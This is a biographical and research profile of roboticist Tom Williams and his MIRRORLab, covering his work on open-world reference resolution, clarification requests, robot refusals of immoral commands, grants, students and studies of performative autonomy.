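# Tom Williams: robotics researcher and director of the MIRRORLab at Colorado School of Mines

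## Education and doctoral research at Tufts, 2011 to 2017

Tom Williams is an associate professor of computer science at Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university in Golden, Colorado, where he directs the Mines Interactive Robotics Research Lab (MIRRORLab). He works in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots communicate and work together, and how designers should build robots to do so. He focuses on language-capable robots, which understand and produce ordinary spoken or written language. Williams began with the engineering problem of getting a robot to work out what a person means, and has come to argue about how robots' speech affects the people who hear it and whom roboticists should refuse to work for.

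Williams earned a BA in computer science from Hamilton College in 2011, followed by a master's in computer science in 2013 and a joint PhD in computer science and cognitive science in 2017, both from Tufts University, according to his Colorado School of Mines faculty page, *Tom Williams*. Cognitive science shaped his method. Speaking to Hamilton College (2021), he argued for taking theories from psychological experiments, programming them into comprehensive software systems, and seeing how well they hold up. Many AI researchers instead train statistical models for particular tasks.

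As a student he took part in three doctoral consortia, where researchers discuss students' unfinished theses. Colorado School of Mines lists them as the 2014 YRRSDS, a meeting of young researchers in spoken dialogue systems; the 2015 HRI conference; and the 2016 AAAI artificial intelligence conference. He also held a teaching fellowship at the Tufts Graduate Institute for Teaching in 2015.

### Scheutz's laboratory and DIARC

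Williams's adviser was Matthias Scheutz, who has one doctorate in philosophy and another in cognitive and computer science, and who runs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts. "Ultimately, I want to understand what it takes to build a mind," Scheutz said in Tufts Now's *What Would R2-D2 Do?* He thought other groups were working on separate pieces, such as machine vision or language, and that somebody had to make the pieces run together. The laboratory's showpiece was Cindy, a robot with a metal frame on a two-wheeled base and a large white plastic head. In one video, Cindy is asked to find a first-aid kit and replies that it does not know what one looks like. A student explains that it is a white box with a red cross, and the robot finds the box in an otherwise empty room and picks it up.

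The laboratory's robot architecture is DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition), a software framework that connects a robot's perception, memory, reasoning, language and action. A speech recogniser and a parser turn speech into logical formulae. A manager for dialogue, beliefs and goals then determines whether the robot should answer, act or ask a question. DIARC's components can run on different computers and need not share a single format for knowledge, so the vision software can store objects in one way and the mapping software can store rooms in another. This makes it harder to interpret a sentence that mentions a person, a room and a box together.

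In his 2017 dissertation, *Situated Natural Language Interaction in Uncertain and Open Worlds*, Williams addressed several assumptions that he argued were built into earlier systems. Their designers, he wrote, assumed that a robot's knowledge is certain, complete, and stored in one place and one format, and that people mention only one kind of thing at a time. They also assumed that every utterance is a direct command whose meaning does not vary with context.

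Reference resolution means working out which object, place or person a phrase such as "the box in the kitchen" refers to. In *A Domain-Independent Model of Open-World Reference Resolution*, Williams and Scheutz pointed out that most research assumed a closed world, in which the set of possible answers is known in advance. Their model instead assumes an open world, in which people may mention things that the robot has not yet met or stored. *Grounding Natural Language References to Unvisited and Hypothetical Locations* (Williams, Cantrell and colleagues, 2013), an early paper from the laboratory, described how a robot using the closed-world approach could follow directions to a new room and still have no record of it afterwards, because nothing had added the room to its map.

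### One command, step by step

In *A Framework for Resolving Open-World Referential Expressions in Distributed Heterogeneous Knowledge Bases*, Williams and Scheutz (2016) traced a sentence spoken by a man named Bob through the system: "Jim would like the ball that is in the room across from the kitchen." The robot has records of the kitchen and a room across from it, where the only recorded object is a table. It also has records of some balls, but none in that room.

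The parser produces a set of conditions on three unknowns: X is a ball, X is in Y, Y is a room, Y is across from Z, and Z is a kitchen. People, places and objects have separate knowledge bases, each accessed through a program that Williams and Scheutz call a consultant. A consultant lists the kinds of condition it can evaluate and supplies a list of candidates. It also returns the probability that a condition holds for given candidates, and it can add new entries to its knowledge base. The search program therefore doesn't depend on how the map or vision system stores its data. The system can postpone computationally demanding evaluations, such as whether two places are within five minutes' walk of each other, until a sentence requires them.

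The program determines from the published lists that X must be an object and that Y and Z must be places. The object consultant returns four candidates, whose probabilities of being a ball are 0.92, 0.82, 0 and 0. The program discards any below 0.1, which leaves two. It takes the likelier one, pairs it with each known place, and multiplies its probability by the probability that the place is a room; one pairing comes to 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. At each step it works on the partial answer with the highest product so far, a procedure called best-first search. It looks for the assignment *h* of known things to unknowns that maximises ∏ P(*s* | *h*) over all the conditions *s*. Multiplying the probabilities treats the conditions as independent, which is a simplification.

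Here every combination fails because no known ball is in a room opposite a kitchen. The algorithm, POWER (Probabilistic Open-World Entity Resolution), then removes X and every condition that mentions it, and searches again for the room alone. It finds one with a probability of 0.70. The object consultant creates a new entry, o5, and records that o5 is a ball, and the place consultant records that the room contains o5. The robot now has an entry for something its sensors have not detected. In *Reference in Robotics*, Williams and Scheutz (2019) argue that such entries are necessary because an algorithm that ties every symbol to perceptual data cannot handle things a robot has only heard about.

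Giving up on the ball and keeping the kitchen relies on the assumption that people usually describe an unfamiliar thing by its relation to a more familiar one. The program therefore drops the thing described before the landmarks. Williams and Scheutz call this assumption critical in *POWER*, and their test shows where it fails. They gave 40 people a list of 17 invented characters, with some facts marked as doubtful, and 16 descriptions such as "the baker's brother". The participants said whom each description meant and whether the list needed a new entry. POWER's output included the most common human answer for 14 of the 16 descriptions, but this count is generous because the algorithm returned two or three equally likely answers for five of the 14.

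Both failures involved an unknown landmark. When people heard "Marion's daughter Kristy", they picked the Kristy already on the list and added a Marion, whereas POWER created a second Kristy. Williams and Scheutz argue that POWER's error is preferable because merging two records later is easier than separating one that combines two people. The researchers also supplied the descriptions in logical form and set the order of the unknowns by hand, so the test skipped some of the hard parts of processing language.

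Search speed was another limit. Splitting the knowledge between two consultants made the search up to three times faster in trials with at most 160 entries, but search time still grew exponentially with the number of entries. Williams and Scheutz expected shortcuts, such as checking recently mentioned things first, to reduce the problem.

### Short words and indirect requests

After saying "the ball that is in the room across from the kitchen" once, people switch to "it". In 1993 the linguists Jeanette Gundel, Nancy Hedberg and Ron Zacharski proposed the Givenness Hierarchy, which links the form of a phrase to the status its referent has in the listener's mind. The form therefore suggested where to look first for the referent. The hierarchy has six levels, and anything at one level also meets the requirements of all the levels below it.

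| Level | Typical English form |
|---|---|
| In focus | it |
| Activated | this, that, this ball |
| Familiar | that ball |
| Uniquely identifiable | the ball |
| Referential | this ball (introducing a new one: "I saw this ball...") |
| Type identifiable | a ball |

Williams's version of the algorithm, GH-POWER, supplements the robot's long-term memory with small stores for the focus of attention, short-term memory and the current conversation. The form of a phrase guides where the robot searches. For example, "it" refers to something in focus, so the robot doesn't have to search every object and room it has recorded.

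After finding the referent, the robot must still work out what the speaker wants it to do. Bob said that Jim would like a ball, but never told the robot to fetch anything. Similarly, "Could you get the ball?" is literally a question about ability. Linguists call such utterances indirect speech acts, and the dissertation includes experimental evidence of how much people use them with robots. Williams handled them with rules that link an utterance and a context to an intention. One rule gives 95 per cent confidence that a speaker who says somebody would like something wants the robot to bring it.

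In *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions*, Williams, Briggs and colleagues showed how context can change the meaning of a sentence, using the example "Commander Z needs a medical kit", spoken by a man named Jim. If Jim believes he outranks the robot, the sentence is an order to fetch a kit. If he believes the robot outranks him, he probably wants to know where the kits are. The rules refer to Jim's beliefs about rank rather than the robot's stored information, because his intentions depend on what he believes.

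### Belief intervals and clarification requests

Williams used Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of ordinary probability, to give each interpretation two numbers. *Belief* is the total weight of evidence that supports a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the weight that supports its opposite. The difference between them measures ignorance, meaning the weight that supports neither the claim nor its opposite.

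In an invented example, a robot hears "Could you get the mug?" and its evidence gives a weight of 0.6 to "this is a request" and 0.1 to "this is a question about ability", leaving 0.3 uncommitted. Belief that it is a request is 0.6 and plausibility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the interval is [0.6, 0.9]. An interval of [0.5, 0.5] would mean that the evidence is complete and evenly balanced. A single probability cannot distinguish incomplete evidence from evenly balanced evidence. Williams and colleagues also chose this approach because the usual Bayesian method would need a prior probability for every combination of intention and context, and nobody has those figures.

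The robot needs a clarification request, a question asked because it cannot tell which of several meanings the speaker intended, when an interval is too wide or too close to the middle. For an interval [α, β], with γ = 1 + β − α, Williams and colleagues computed

λ = 1 + (β/γ) log₂(β/γ) + ((1 − α)/γ) log₂((1 − α)/γ).

A λ near 1 means little uncertainty remains, and the robot asks when λ is below 0.1. The invented interval [0.6, 0.9] gives a λ of about 0.11, so the robot would fetch the mug. If 0.1 of the weight moved from "request" to "uncommitted", the interval would become [0.5, 0.9] and λ would fall to about 0.06, so the robot would ask first.

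In the medical-kit dialogue, a robot was unsure how Jim viewed their ranks. It assigned an interval of [0.47, 0.67] to him wanting it to fetch a kit and [0.33, 0.54] to him wanting to know where to find one, so it asked which he wanted. The designer chooses the threshold for asking, and small differences matter near it. When speech was moderately unclear, the robot asked another question after a reply with an interval of [0.52, 1.0], but not after a different reply with [0.55, 1.0]. Williams and colleagues concede that the second case might also deserve a question, and suggest raising the threshold for anyone who wants one.

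The same method handles uncertainty about which object a person means. Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, gave a simulated robot the sentence "I need the medkit" when it had records of a red one and a white one. The two fitted the description with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.92, which became 0.47 and 0.53 once scaled to sum to one. Neither was likely enough to settle on, so the robot asked whether the speaker needed the white medkit or the red one. The robot does not ask for clarification just because an object is unknown. Told to go to a room at the end of the hall that is missing from its map, it adds the room and sets off, because the new room is the only candidate. A mistaken speaker could therefore send the robot looking for a room that does not exist.

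Williams and Scheutz also asked people how a robot should phrase its questions. Thirty participants imagined ordering a robot to pick up a mug. When there were two mugs, 70 per cent wanted the robot to name the options, but only 20 per cent did when there were three. Eighty per cent preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean...?". The second wording does not show that the robot has understood the purpose of the order.

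A larger study compared the system's questions with ones written by other people. The 182 participants chose the robot's version 18 per cent of the time, against an average of 25 per cent for each human version. When there were two objects, they chose the robot's "Do you need the green bottle or do you need the silver bottle?" only 9 per cent of the time, but chose the same question without the second "do you need" 45 per cent of the time. The researchers changed the software to produce the shorter form, though they had not yet tested the new version against the others. Their concern was whether the questions were clear and natural; Williams's later work revealed a moral problem with asking them.

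### Real robots and the wheelchair

Much of this work ran only in simulation, including the robot that went after the ball and the one with two medkits. When Williams and Scheutz published POWER, they had not tested it in a user study on a physical robot. The dialogue about Commander Z did run in real time on a PR2, a two-armed research robot made by Willow Garage, but Williams and colleagues wrote that the demonstration "is clearly not an evaluation". They doubted that anyone yet knew how to evaluate such a system, or how many dialogues and rules a fair test would need.

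The dissertation's main application was Vulcan, an intelligent wheelchair from the University of Michigan. Williams surveyed earlier language-controlled wheelchairs, then worked with Collin Johnson, Benjamin Kuipers and Scheutz to connect the Tufts language software to Vulcan's mapping and navigation system. Such a wheelchair normally operates in an open world, because its user will mention rooms it has never entered. Williams presents the combined system, implemented on real hardware, as an advance on existing language-controlled wheelchairs. This claim covers what the wheelchair can understand, but not how much it would help a disabled person over months of daily use.

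Large language models have since taken over much of the work of interpreting commands. Brazeau, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes using one to extract the relevant information from a person's words before separate software assigns goals to the robots. Researchers still build architectures of the older kind around explicit knowledge and reasoning. In *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025) take this approach because they want robots whose decisions people can inspect and trust.

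Six grants from the US Office of Naval Research and two from the National Science Foundation paid for part of the doctoral work. Williams completed the PhD in May 2017 and joined Mines that August.

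## The MIRRORLab: people, grants and awards

Williams joined Mines as an assistant professor in August 2017 and founded the MIRRORLab in its computer science department. *Improving the human-robot relationship, one successful conversation at a time*, a profile by Rusch that Mines published in January 2020, retells two stories that Williams regards as failures of communication. Hospital workers found a robot so annoying that they locked it in a storage closet, and groups of schoolchildren abused robots in a shopping mall. Williams said that people need no special equipment or training to talk to a robot, but that they expect a robot that talks to interact as a person would, and stop using it if it annoys them.

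In 2020 the lab sought ways to build trust and rapport between robots and the people who work with them. It still studies language-capable robots, but according to MIRRORLab's *Research*, most of its recent work concerns how roboticists wield power. The lab analyses that power through Black feminist thought and uses feminist design methods to look for fairer ways to use it. None of the nine funded projects the lab lists is mainly about power. Sponsors have paid for research on memory, moral language, trust, augmented reality and the control of robot teams.

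The Mines board of trustees gave Williams tenure and promoted him to associate professor for 2022–2023, as Rusch reported in *19 Mines faculty members awarded promotion, tenure for 2022-2023*. The promotion came a year early, according to Tufts University's *Computer science alumnus promoted*. He is still an associate professor, and Mines Newsroom's *25 Mines faculty members awarded promotion, tenure* does not list him among the promotions for 2026–2027. He is affiliated with the university's programmes in robotics and in humanitarian engineering and science.

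Williams taught computer vision in his first semester and a course on linguistic human-robot interaction in his second. His personal page at Colorado School of Mines lists Robot Ethics every spring from 2019 to 2022, Human-Robot Interaction every autumn from 2019 to 2021, and a spring 2022 course called De-Coding the Human Race. Robot Ethics had both a computer science and a humanities course code. Williams and his colleagues also tried using robot ethics experiments as a classroom activity to give students practice in ethical reasoning. A symposium on AI education gave him its New and Future AI Educator Award in 2017 and invited him back the next year.

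### Three early-career grants

Williams has won three early-career awards, from NASA, the US Air Force and the National Science Foundation (NSF). These are research grants for people near the start of their careers, and they pay for proposed projects rather than reward past work.

In *Performance of Autonomy and Identity*, his project for NASA's 2019 Early Career Faculty class, Williams proposed to study robots aboard the Gateway, a space station NASA was then planning for lunar orbit. Robots would look after the station while no crew was aboard and have to communicate with both astronauts and ground controllers.

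Half of the project concerned performative autonomy, in which a robot acts as if it were less independent than it is. A robot facing a choice can act without telling its supervisor, act and report what it did, ask for permission, or ask for advice. The first option adds no work for the supervisor. Asking an unnecessary question might build trust, but it takes up the supervisor's attention and some of the limited radio bandwidth. A distant robot, such as one near Mars, would also wait a long time for a reply.

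The other half concerned identity. The Gateway's robots would all belong to one networked system, so any separate names and personalities would be a performance for the crew. Williams wanted to know how this performance affects whether people trust individual robots or the system as a whole.

The Air Force grant came through the Young Investigator Research Program of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). Applicants had to be US citizens or permanent residents at US institutions, have earned a doctorate within the past seven years, and show promise in basic research of military interest. AFOSR received more than 220 proposals in response to a 2019 call and funded 42, each with $450,000 over three years.

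Williams's project, "Calibrated Norm Violation Response in Human-Machine Teaming", was about how strongly a robot should object when somebody breaks a norm or tells the robot to break one. He planned to find out what affects people's judgements of a violation, choose measures for a robot's response, and build and test a computational model of how strong the response should be. AFOSR later added money for a larger experiment and a study of how gender affects the way people reason about a robot's objections.

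In November 2021, Hamilton College reported that Williams had won a CAREER award, which it described as NSF's highest award for junior faculty. The award provided $549,999 over five years for "Cognitively-Informed Memory Models for Language-Capable Robots", according to Rusch in *Tom Williams wins NSF CAREER Award to improve robotic communication skills*.

The project returns to a problem from his doctoral work, in which small memory stores let a robot avoid searching everything it knew. Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind and use at once. Williams argues that its small size is an advantage. Just after someone describes a place to a robot, the properties they mentioned are still in its working memory. The robot can reuse those properties to refer to the place, without comparing everything it knows about it, and the speaker will find the description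 easy to understand. Information also leaves working memory quickly, so what remains is less likely to be out of date.

Williams planned to test different ways for the robot to forget, varying how fast information decays and how much new information displaces old. He would also compare limits on memory for each object, for each of the consultants that manage the robot's knowledge bases, and for the whole architecture. In a later phase, the robot's current goals would affect what it keeps in memory. He proposed to judge each design by its accuracy, naturalness, computing demands, ease of understanding and likeness to human speech. These criteria can conflict, and Williams told Rusch that the best model of a human mind might not be the best design for an efficient robot. The grant also covered workshops at which researchers would write teaching material for universities and schools.

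### Collaborators and the other grants

Qin Zhu, a specialist in engineering ethics and Chinese philosophy, was an assistant professor of humanities at Mines when he and Williams began working on how robots should refuse immoral commands. Zhu is now at Virginia Tech. Most earlier work on robot ethics was deontological, treating actions as right or wrong in themselves. This suits programmers, who can give a robot a list of forbidden acts. Zhu brought in Confucian role ethics, in which the morality of an action depends on how well it fits a person's roles and relationships.

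Williams gave Rusch the example of a robot teaching students a game. One student leaves the room to take a phone call, and the others ask the robot for a hint. The robot could reply that giving a hint is wrong, or that a good instructor would not give one. Williams suggested that the second answer might make the students think harder about why the request was unacceptable. But the robot can give that answer only if it knows what people expect of an instructor, a friend or a teammate.

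NSF funded this work as "Role-Based Norm Violation Response in Human-Robot Teams", award 1909847, with Williams and Zhu as the investigators at Mines. Neurotree, a database of academic careers, dates the grant to 2019–2022 and gives its abstract. The researchers planned to compare the two kinds of refusal among Mines undergraduates and US Air Force Academy cadets, two groups with different relationships and rules. They planned to measure trust, likeability, workload and the strength of people's norms, and then enable DIARC, the robot architecture from Scheutz's laboratory, to choose between the two kinds of refusal.

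The psychologists Elizabeth Phillips and Boyoung Kim, both at George Mason University, and Ewart de Visser brought experience in testing such ideas on people. Wen's *Curriculum Vitae* lists papers by members of this group on whether a robot's moral advice makes people more honest or more generous. Phillips, Kim and Zhu also work with Williams on a second AFOSR project, to develop ways to measure how far a robot counts as a moral agent. The project uses a framework by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders and measures autonomy, adaptability, interactivity and the capacity for moral action.

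The NSF funded APERTURE, a project by Williams and Leanne Hirshfield of the University of Colorado Boulder on robots that communicate with people wearing augmented-reality headsets. A robot can circle an object in the headset, describe it in words, or do both. A long description is a poor choice for somebody who is already listening for something else, so the researchers wanted to distinguish between auditory, visual and working-memory load. Hirshfield measures mental workload with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses sensors on a person's head to detect changes in blood oxygen that indicate which parts of the brain are most active. Christopher Wickens of Colorado State University also collaborated. MIRRORLab credits APERTURE with a major part in establishing virtual, augmented and mixed reality for HRI as a research field.

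The roboticists Neil Dantam, at Mines, and Hao Zhang, now at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked with Williams on another NSF project, "Context-Aware Ethical Autonomy for Language Capable Robots". Over four years, Williams's group studied how robots should reject commands. Dantam's group developed a way for a robot to prove that a movement is impossible and explain why, and Zhang's group worked on recognising places that look alike or change with the seasons. A robot deciding whether to refuse an order may need to know where it is and whether the action is possible, as well as whether it is permissible. The groups combined their work in a robot that rejects commands according to context. NSF lists *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* under this award, number 1849348. It lists *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, a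 2022 paper by Ruchen Wen, Zhao Han and Williams, under both this award and the role-ethics one.

Dantam and Zhang are also partners in a project for the US Office of Naval Research that builds on part of Williams's doctoral work. His earlier software used the Givenness Hierarchy to work out what a person meant by "it" or "that ball". The Navy project uses the same theory to decide which phrase a robot should say, so the robot has to estimate whether an object is already at the centre of its listener's attention or merely familiar. Dantam and Williams are also designing interfaces, with money from the Army Research Laboratory, that let one person set goals for a team of robots.

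The military sponsored four of the lab's nine listed projects, two through AFOSR and one each through the Navy and the Army. NSF sponsored four and NASA one. Williams has since argued that roboticists should refuse to work with the police, and the lab's dependence on military money is relevant to how far that principle extends.

### Members and graduates

In March 2026, the MIRRORLab's *People* page listed one postdoctoral researcher (Sawyer Collins), four doctoral students, two master's students and 14 undergraduates working under Williams. By then, five people had completed doctorates in the lab and four postdoctoral researchers had left. The table gives their positions as the lab listed them that month.

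| Name | Time in the lab | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Blake Jackson | PhD, 2021 | Assistant professor, Colorado College |
| Ruchen Wen | PhD, 2023 | Assistant professor, Colgate University |
| Saad Elbeleidy | PhD, 2024 | Executive director, Peerbots |
| Terran Mott | PhD, 2024 | Positive Sum VC |
| Alexandra Bejarano | PhD, 2025 | Postdoctoral researcher, Virginia Tech |
| Santosh Balajee Banisetty | Postdoc, to 2021 | Founder, Zebu Intelligent Systems |
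| Sayanti Roy | Postdoc, to 2022 | Assistant professor, Purdue University Northwest |
| Zhao Han | Postdoc, to 2023 | Assistant professor, University of South Florida |
| Peng Gao | Postdoc, to 2024 (shared with Hao Zhang) | Assistant professor, North Carolina State University |

Five of the nine had become assistant professors. Elbeleidy went to Peerbots, which shares its name with an unfunded project at the lab. The project is developing software to help "care wizards", people who operate robots remotely in care settings, write a robot's material, run a session and analyse it afterwards.

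Bejarano's dissertation addressed the question of identity that Williams had raised for NASA. It examined what leads people to see a group of robots as separate individuals or as one hive mind, and what happens to that impression when a personality moves from one robot body to another. The dissertation won the Rath Research Award, which Mines gives for the doctoral thesis with the greatest potential for societal impact, according to Colorado School of Mines' *Computer Science PhD wins Rath Research Award at Spring 2025 Graduate Commencement*.

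Wen worked on the role-ethics project from 2018 to 2023, served as a teaching assistant for Robot Ethics, and co-taught computer vision with Williams in 2022. They continued to collaborate after Wen left, and at the 2024 HRI conference in Boulder, Colorado, they and three others organised "Scarecrows in Oz", a workshop on large language models. dblp's *HRI 2024* lists Williams as one of the five editors of that year's conference proceedings.

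### Undergraduates and the 2026 mentoring award

In March 2026, 14 undergraduates made up two thirds of the group under Williams. Five of them were studying subjects other than computer science, such as mechanical engineering, design engineering and quantitative biosciences. The lab also lists more than 60 former undergraduate members and ten high-school students who came for a summer.

Students can work on the same questions as the funded projects. In *Norm Violation Response*, Williams invites undergraduates to design and test ways for a robot to refuse a request that is both immoral and impossible. A robot that says only that the request is impossible may make its immorality seem less important.

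Some undergraduates stay in the lab long enough to publish. Alyssa Hanson spent nearly three years there and worked on three projects in HRI and moral psychology, two of which led to papers at the HRI conference, according to Colorado School of Mines' *Spring 2025 Undergraduate Research Scholars COHORT*. Hanson was first author of *The Power of Advice* (2024), a study of how people assign blame when a human or robot adviser is involved. The conference accepted about a quarter of submissions that year. Two of Hanson's co-authors, Nichole Starr and Cloe Emnett, were also undergraduates in the lab, and Wen mentored all three.

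Melody Goldanloo studied how well large language models can assist astronauts. Colorado School of Mines' *Spring 2026 Undergraduate Research Scholars COHORT* describes tests in simulated missions for HERA, a NASA programme in which crews live in a mock spacecraft on the ground. Goldanloo examined how the wording of prompts affected the model's behaviour and people's performance under stress and with communication delays.

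In March 2026, four former undergraduates were studying for doctorates at ETH Zurich, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Colorado Boulder and Mines. Many others had gone to work for companies including Microsoft, Google and Lockheed Martin.

On February 19, 2026, Mines Newsroom announced that Williams had won the Computing Research Association's Undergraduate Research Faculty Mentoring Award, which goes to faculty members who provide exceptional research experience and help students go on to advanced study in computing. Kirshner reported in *Tom Williams honored with CRA Undergraduate Research Faculty Mentoring Award* that he was one of two recipients that year. Iris Bahar, head of the computer science department, nominated him and praised his "boundless energy" and his ability to attract and empower student research teams. Williams credited the students, whose projects he said had ranged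 from social robotics to "mushroom cognition and poetry-centered AI education". Colorado School of Mines gave him its Undergraduate Research Mentor Award in 2025, and he has also received the university's Faculty Excellence Award and W. M. Keck Undergraduate Mentoring Award.

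## What the lab has found about how robots should speak

Williams helped build robots at Tufts that could ask which of two objects a person meant. He and his doctoral student Ryan Blake Jackson later found at Mines that asking such a question can make a robot seem willing to do something wrong.

### Clarification requests about immoral commands

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, gave the example of a person who tells a robot to punch Sean. The robot knows two Seans, so it asks whether to punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. The robot's software, DIARC, included moral reasoning that could reject an order to punch either man. But it produced its question as soon as it found two people named Sean, before working out what the speaker intended, and it checked whether the action was permissible only after the person had answered.

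People usually ask for details because they need them, so anyone who hears the question may infer that the robot will punch one of the two men. If it then refuses to punch Sean Bailey, it still hasn't ruled out punching Sean McColl.

To test whether people draw this inference, Jackson and Williams recruited 60 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped two who failed an attention check. The participants first watched a 15-second video in which a person and Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, talked about an experiment running on a laboratory computer. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

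Participants then watched a ten-second video. In the version that 29 of them saw, the person told Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other 29 saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Both groups repeated the two ratings afterward.

Both ratings rose about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the "knock over" video. The results were over 300 times more probable if the groups really differed than if they didn't (the Bayes factors were 331 for the robot's supposed view and 310 for the participants' own). The participants had started out firmly against knocking over computers, with an average rating of about 2.

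Jackson and Williams acknowledged that the person's order, rather than the robot's question, might have changed the ratings. Hearing about knocked-over computers several times might also have changed them. The control group heard a harmless order, so comparison with it couldn't rule out either explanation.

Jackson and Williams then changed the DIARC software in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) so that it simulates every possible meaning of a command in a temporary copy of its model of the world. The simulation identifies meanings that would require a forbidden action or that the robot could not carry out. If several acceptable meanings remain, the robot asks only about those. If one remains, it announces that it is assuming this meaning and starts work. If none remains, it explains why it cannot do any of them. For example, if the robot is told to "get the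 vase" and may move a plastic vase but not a fragile one, it fetches the plastic vase and explains why it left the other.

In a test of the change, eighty people each watched one of two videos. In both, a person alone in an office asks Pepper to steal the cash box. Pepper asks whether to steal the green box or the red one when running the old software, and refuses to steal either when running the new software. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible (a Bayes factor of 19). The evidence that they thought the robot would disapprove was far stronger (a Bayes factor of about 12,900). They also rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate.

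Both groups heard the same immoral order, so the order cannot explain the difference. But the refusal may have strengthened the norm, instead of the question weakening it. Neither experiment could rule this out, because neither included people who heard an immoral order and no reply. Both measured opinions straight after a short online video, so they give little evidence of how people would behave around a real robot or how long the effect would last. Jackson and Williams used videos in the second experiment because they could not ethically require participants to ask a robot for something they believed was immoral.

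The new method also depends on a list of forbidden actions and states, and on the command having few enough possible meanings to simulate. A command like "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of meanings.

### Refusals and moral advice

Jackson argued in a doctoral dissertation that the politeness of a robot's refusal should match the severity of the violation that prompted it. The lab had found earlier that people like a robot less when the two don't match. A robot that explains only the morality of an action, without considering social strategies such as politeness, may also be less effective, according to *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response* (2022).

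*Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* draws on Confucian ethics to argue that a robot must be willing to rebuke people who propose to violate a shared norm, even if the rebuke is impolite. On this view, a refusal should help people reflect on what they asked for and become more virtuous, and people may like a robot that fails to do this.

The same is true of refusals based on roles. When students ask a robot for a hint while a classmate is away, it can refuse by citing a norm, but this only tells them that the act is wrong. If the robot instead explains what a good instructor would do, it draws their attention to what it owes all of them, including the absent classmate, and perhaps to what they owe each other.

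Roles alone are not enough to guide a robot, because a good subordinate might be expected to obey an order that a good friend would refuse. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams argue for combining Confucian roles with rules. Some Western schools of thought also derive obligations from roles, and *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* compares them with the Confucian approach.

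*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies...* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of message in four experiments with 316 people in total. The experiments tested whether a robot could encourage people to follow norms attached to particular social roles. Role-based messages were not uniformly more effective. Wen and colleagues concluded that these messages may work better when people have a chance to reflect on ethical principles, and that practice afterwards may help people develop the behaviour a role requires. They had drawn the same two conclusions from a smaller body of work in *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*.

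A later replication with 119 people controlled the opportunity for reflection more precisely. Reflection again mattered, but this time regardless of which ethical framework the robot's message used. The result supports giving people time to think, but weakens the case that doing so is especially important for role-based language.

Getting people to act honestly was a harder test because they stood to gain from ignoring the robot. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) examined how far a social robot's moral advice, given before people chose whether to cheat, could encourage them to be honest. An earlier experiment by the group, *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*, used a die-rolling game in which participants could cheat for a larger bonus. Before playing, they watched a video of a human or a small humanoid robot called NAO, who gave either no advice or one of three messages.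 The first was a rule: "Cheating to maximize your bonus is morally wrong behavior." The second, about identity, warned that cheating would make the participant a cheater. The third described what a good member of the Mechanical Turk community would do.

None of the robot's messages reduced cheating, but the role-based message did when a human delivered it. This suggests that the choice of role was not the main problem, even if few people feel much loyalty to an online marketplace.

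Williams and his colleagues often describe language-capable robots as unusually persuasive. The clarification studies with Pepper support this for people's opinions about a hypothetical act. The cheating experiment measured whether people cheated when they could gain by it, and the robot had no detectable influence. The studies differ in too many ways for one to refute the other, but a change in how permissible people rate an act is weak evidence that their behavior would change.

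### Performative autonomy

Williams's NASA project gave a reason for robots to ask more questions, rather than fewer as in the clarification work. People who supervise a capable robot can lose track of what it is doing, and may then be unprepared when it makes a mistake. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, proposed a remedy called performative autonomy, in which the robot asks for advice it does not think it needs so that the supervisor has to consider the robot's situation.

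The intended benefit is situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding why it matters and predicting what will happen next. The risk is a higher mental workload. Roy and colleagues expected that an occasional question about an important decision would improve awareness without adding much work.

In their first experiment, 264 people recruited online watched a simulation of Astrobee, a free-flying robot, carrying cargo aboard the International Space Station. They also had to remember a sequence of numbers, with three levels of difficulty. When Astrobee found a blocked cargo berth, it silently took the best action, asked the participant to approve or reject its plan, or asked the participant to choose between several options. Every 100 seconds the screen went blank and the participant had to say which of three berths was blocked.

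The average awareness score was 0.44 with the silent robot, 0.60 with the yes-or-no question and 0.62 with the choice. Guessing would have produced about 0.33. Participants' ratings of their own workload did not depend on whether the robot asked anything. But the silent robot also gave no information, so the improvement might have come from hearing about the problem rather than from answering a question. Roy and colleagues suggested testing this by comparing questions with plain statements.

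The second experiment, with 318 people, used a robot that sometimes misjudged which berth was blocked or where to put the cargo, and the benefit mostly disappeared. When the number task was easiest, awareness was 0.59 with the silent robot, 0.53 with the choice and 0.34 with the yes-or-no question. When the task was hardest, awareness was 0.57 with the choice and 0.38 with either of the others.

People also answered the choice question correctly more often than the yes-or-no question (78 per cent against 54), and in about nine seconds instead of sixteen. Someone who hears a yes-or-no question may have to work out the best option and then compare it with the robot's. If the robot's plan is wrong, the person must reject it and answer a second question. One possible advantage of the yes-or-no question is that it exposes a faulty plan. The silent robot asked for no answers, so these figures cannot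 show whether either question led to better performance than silence.

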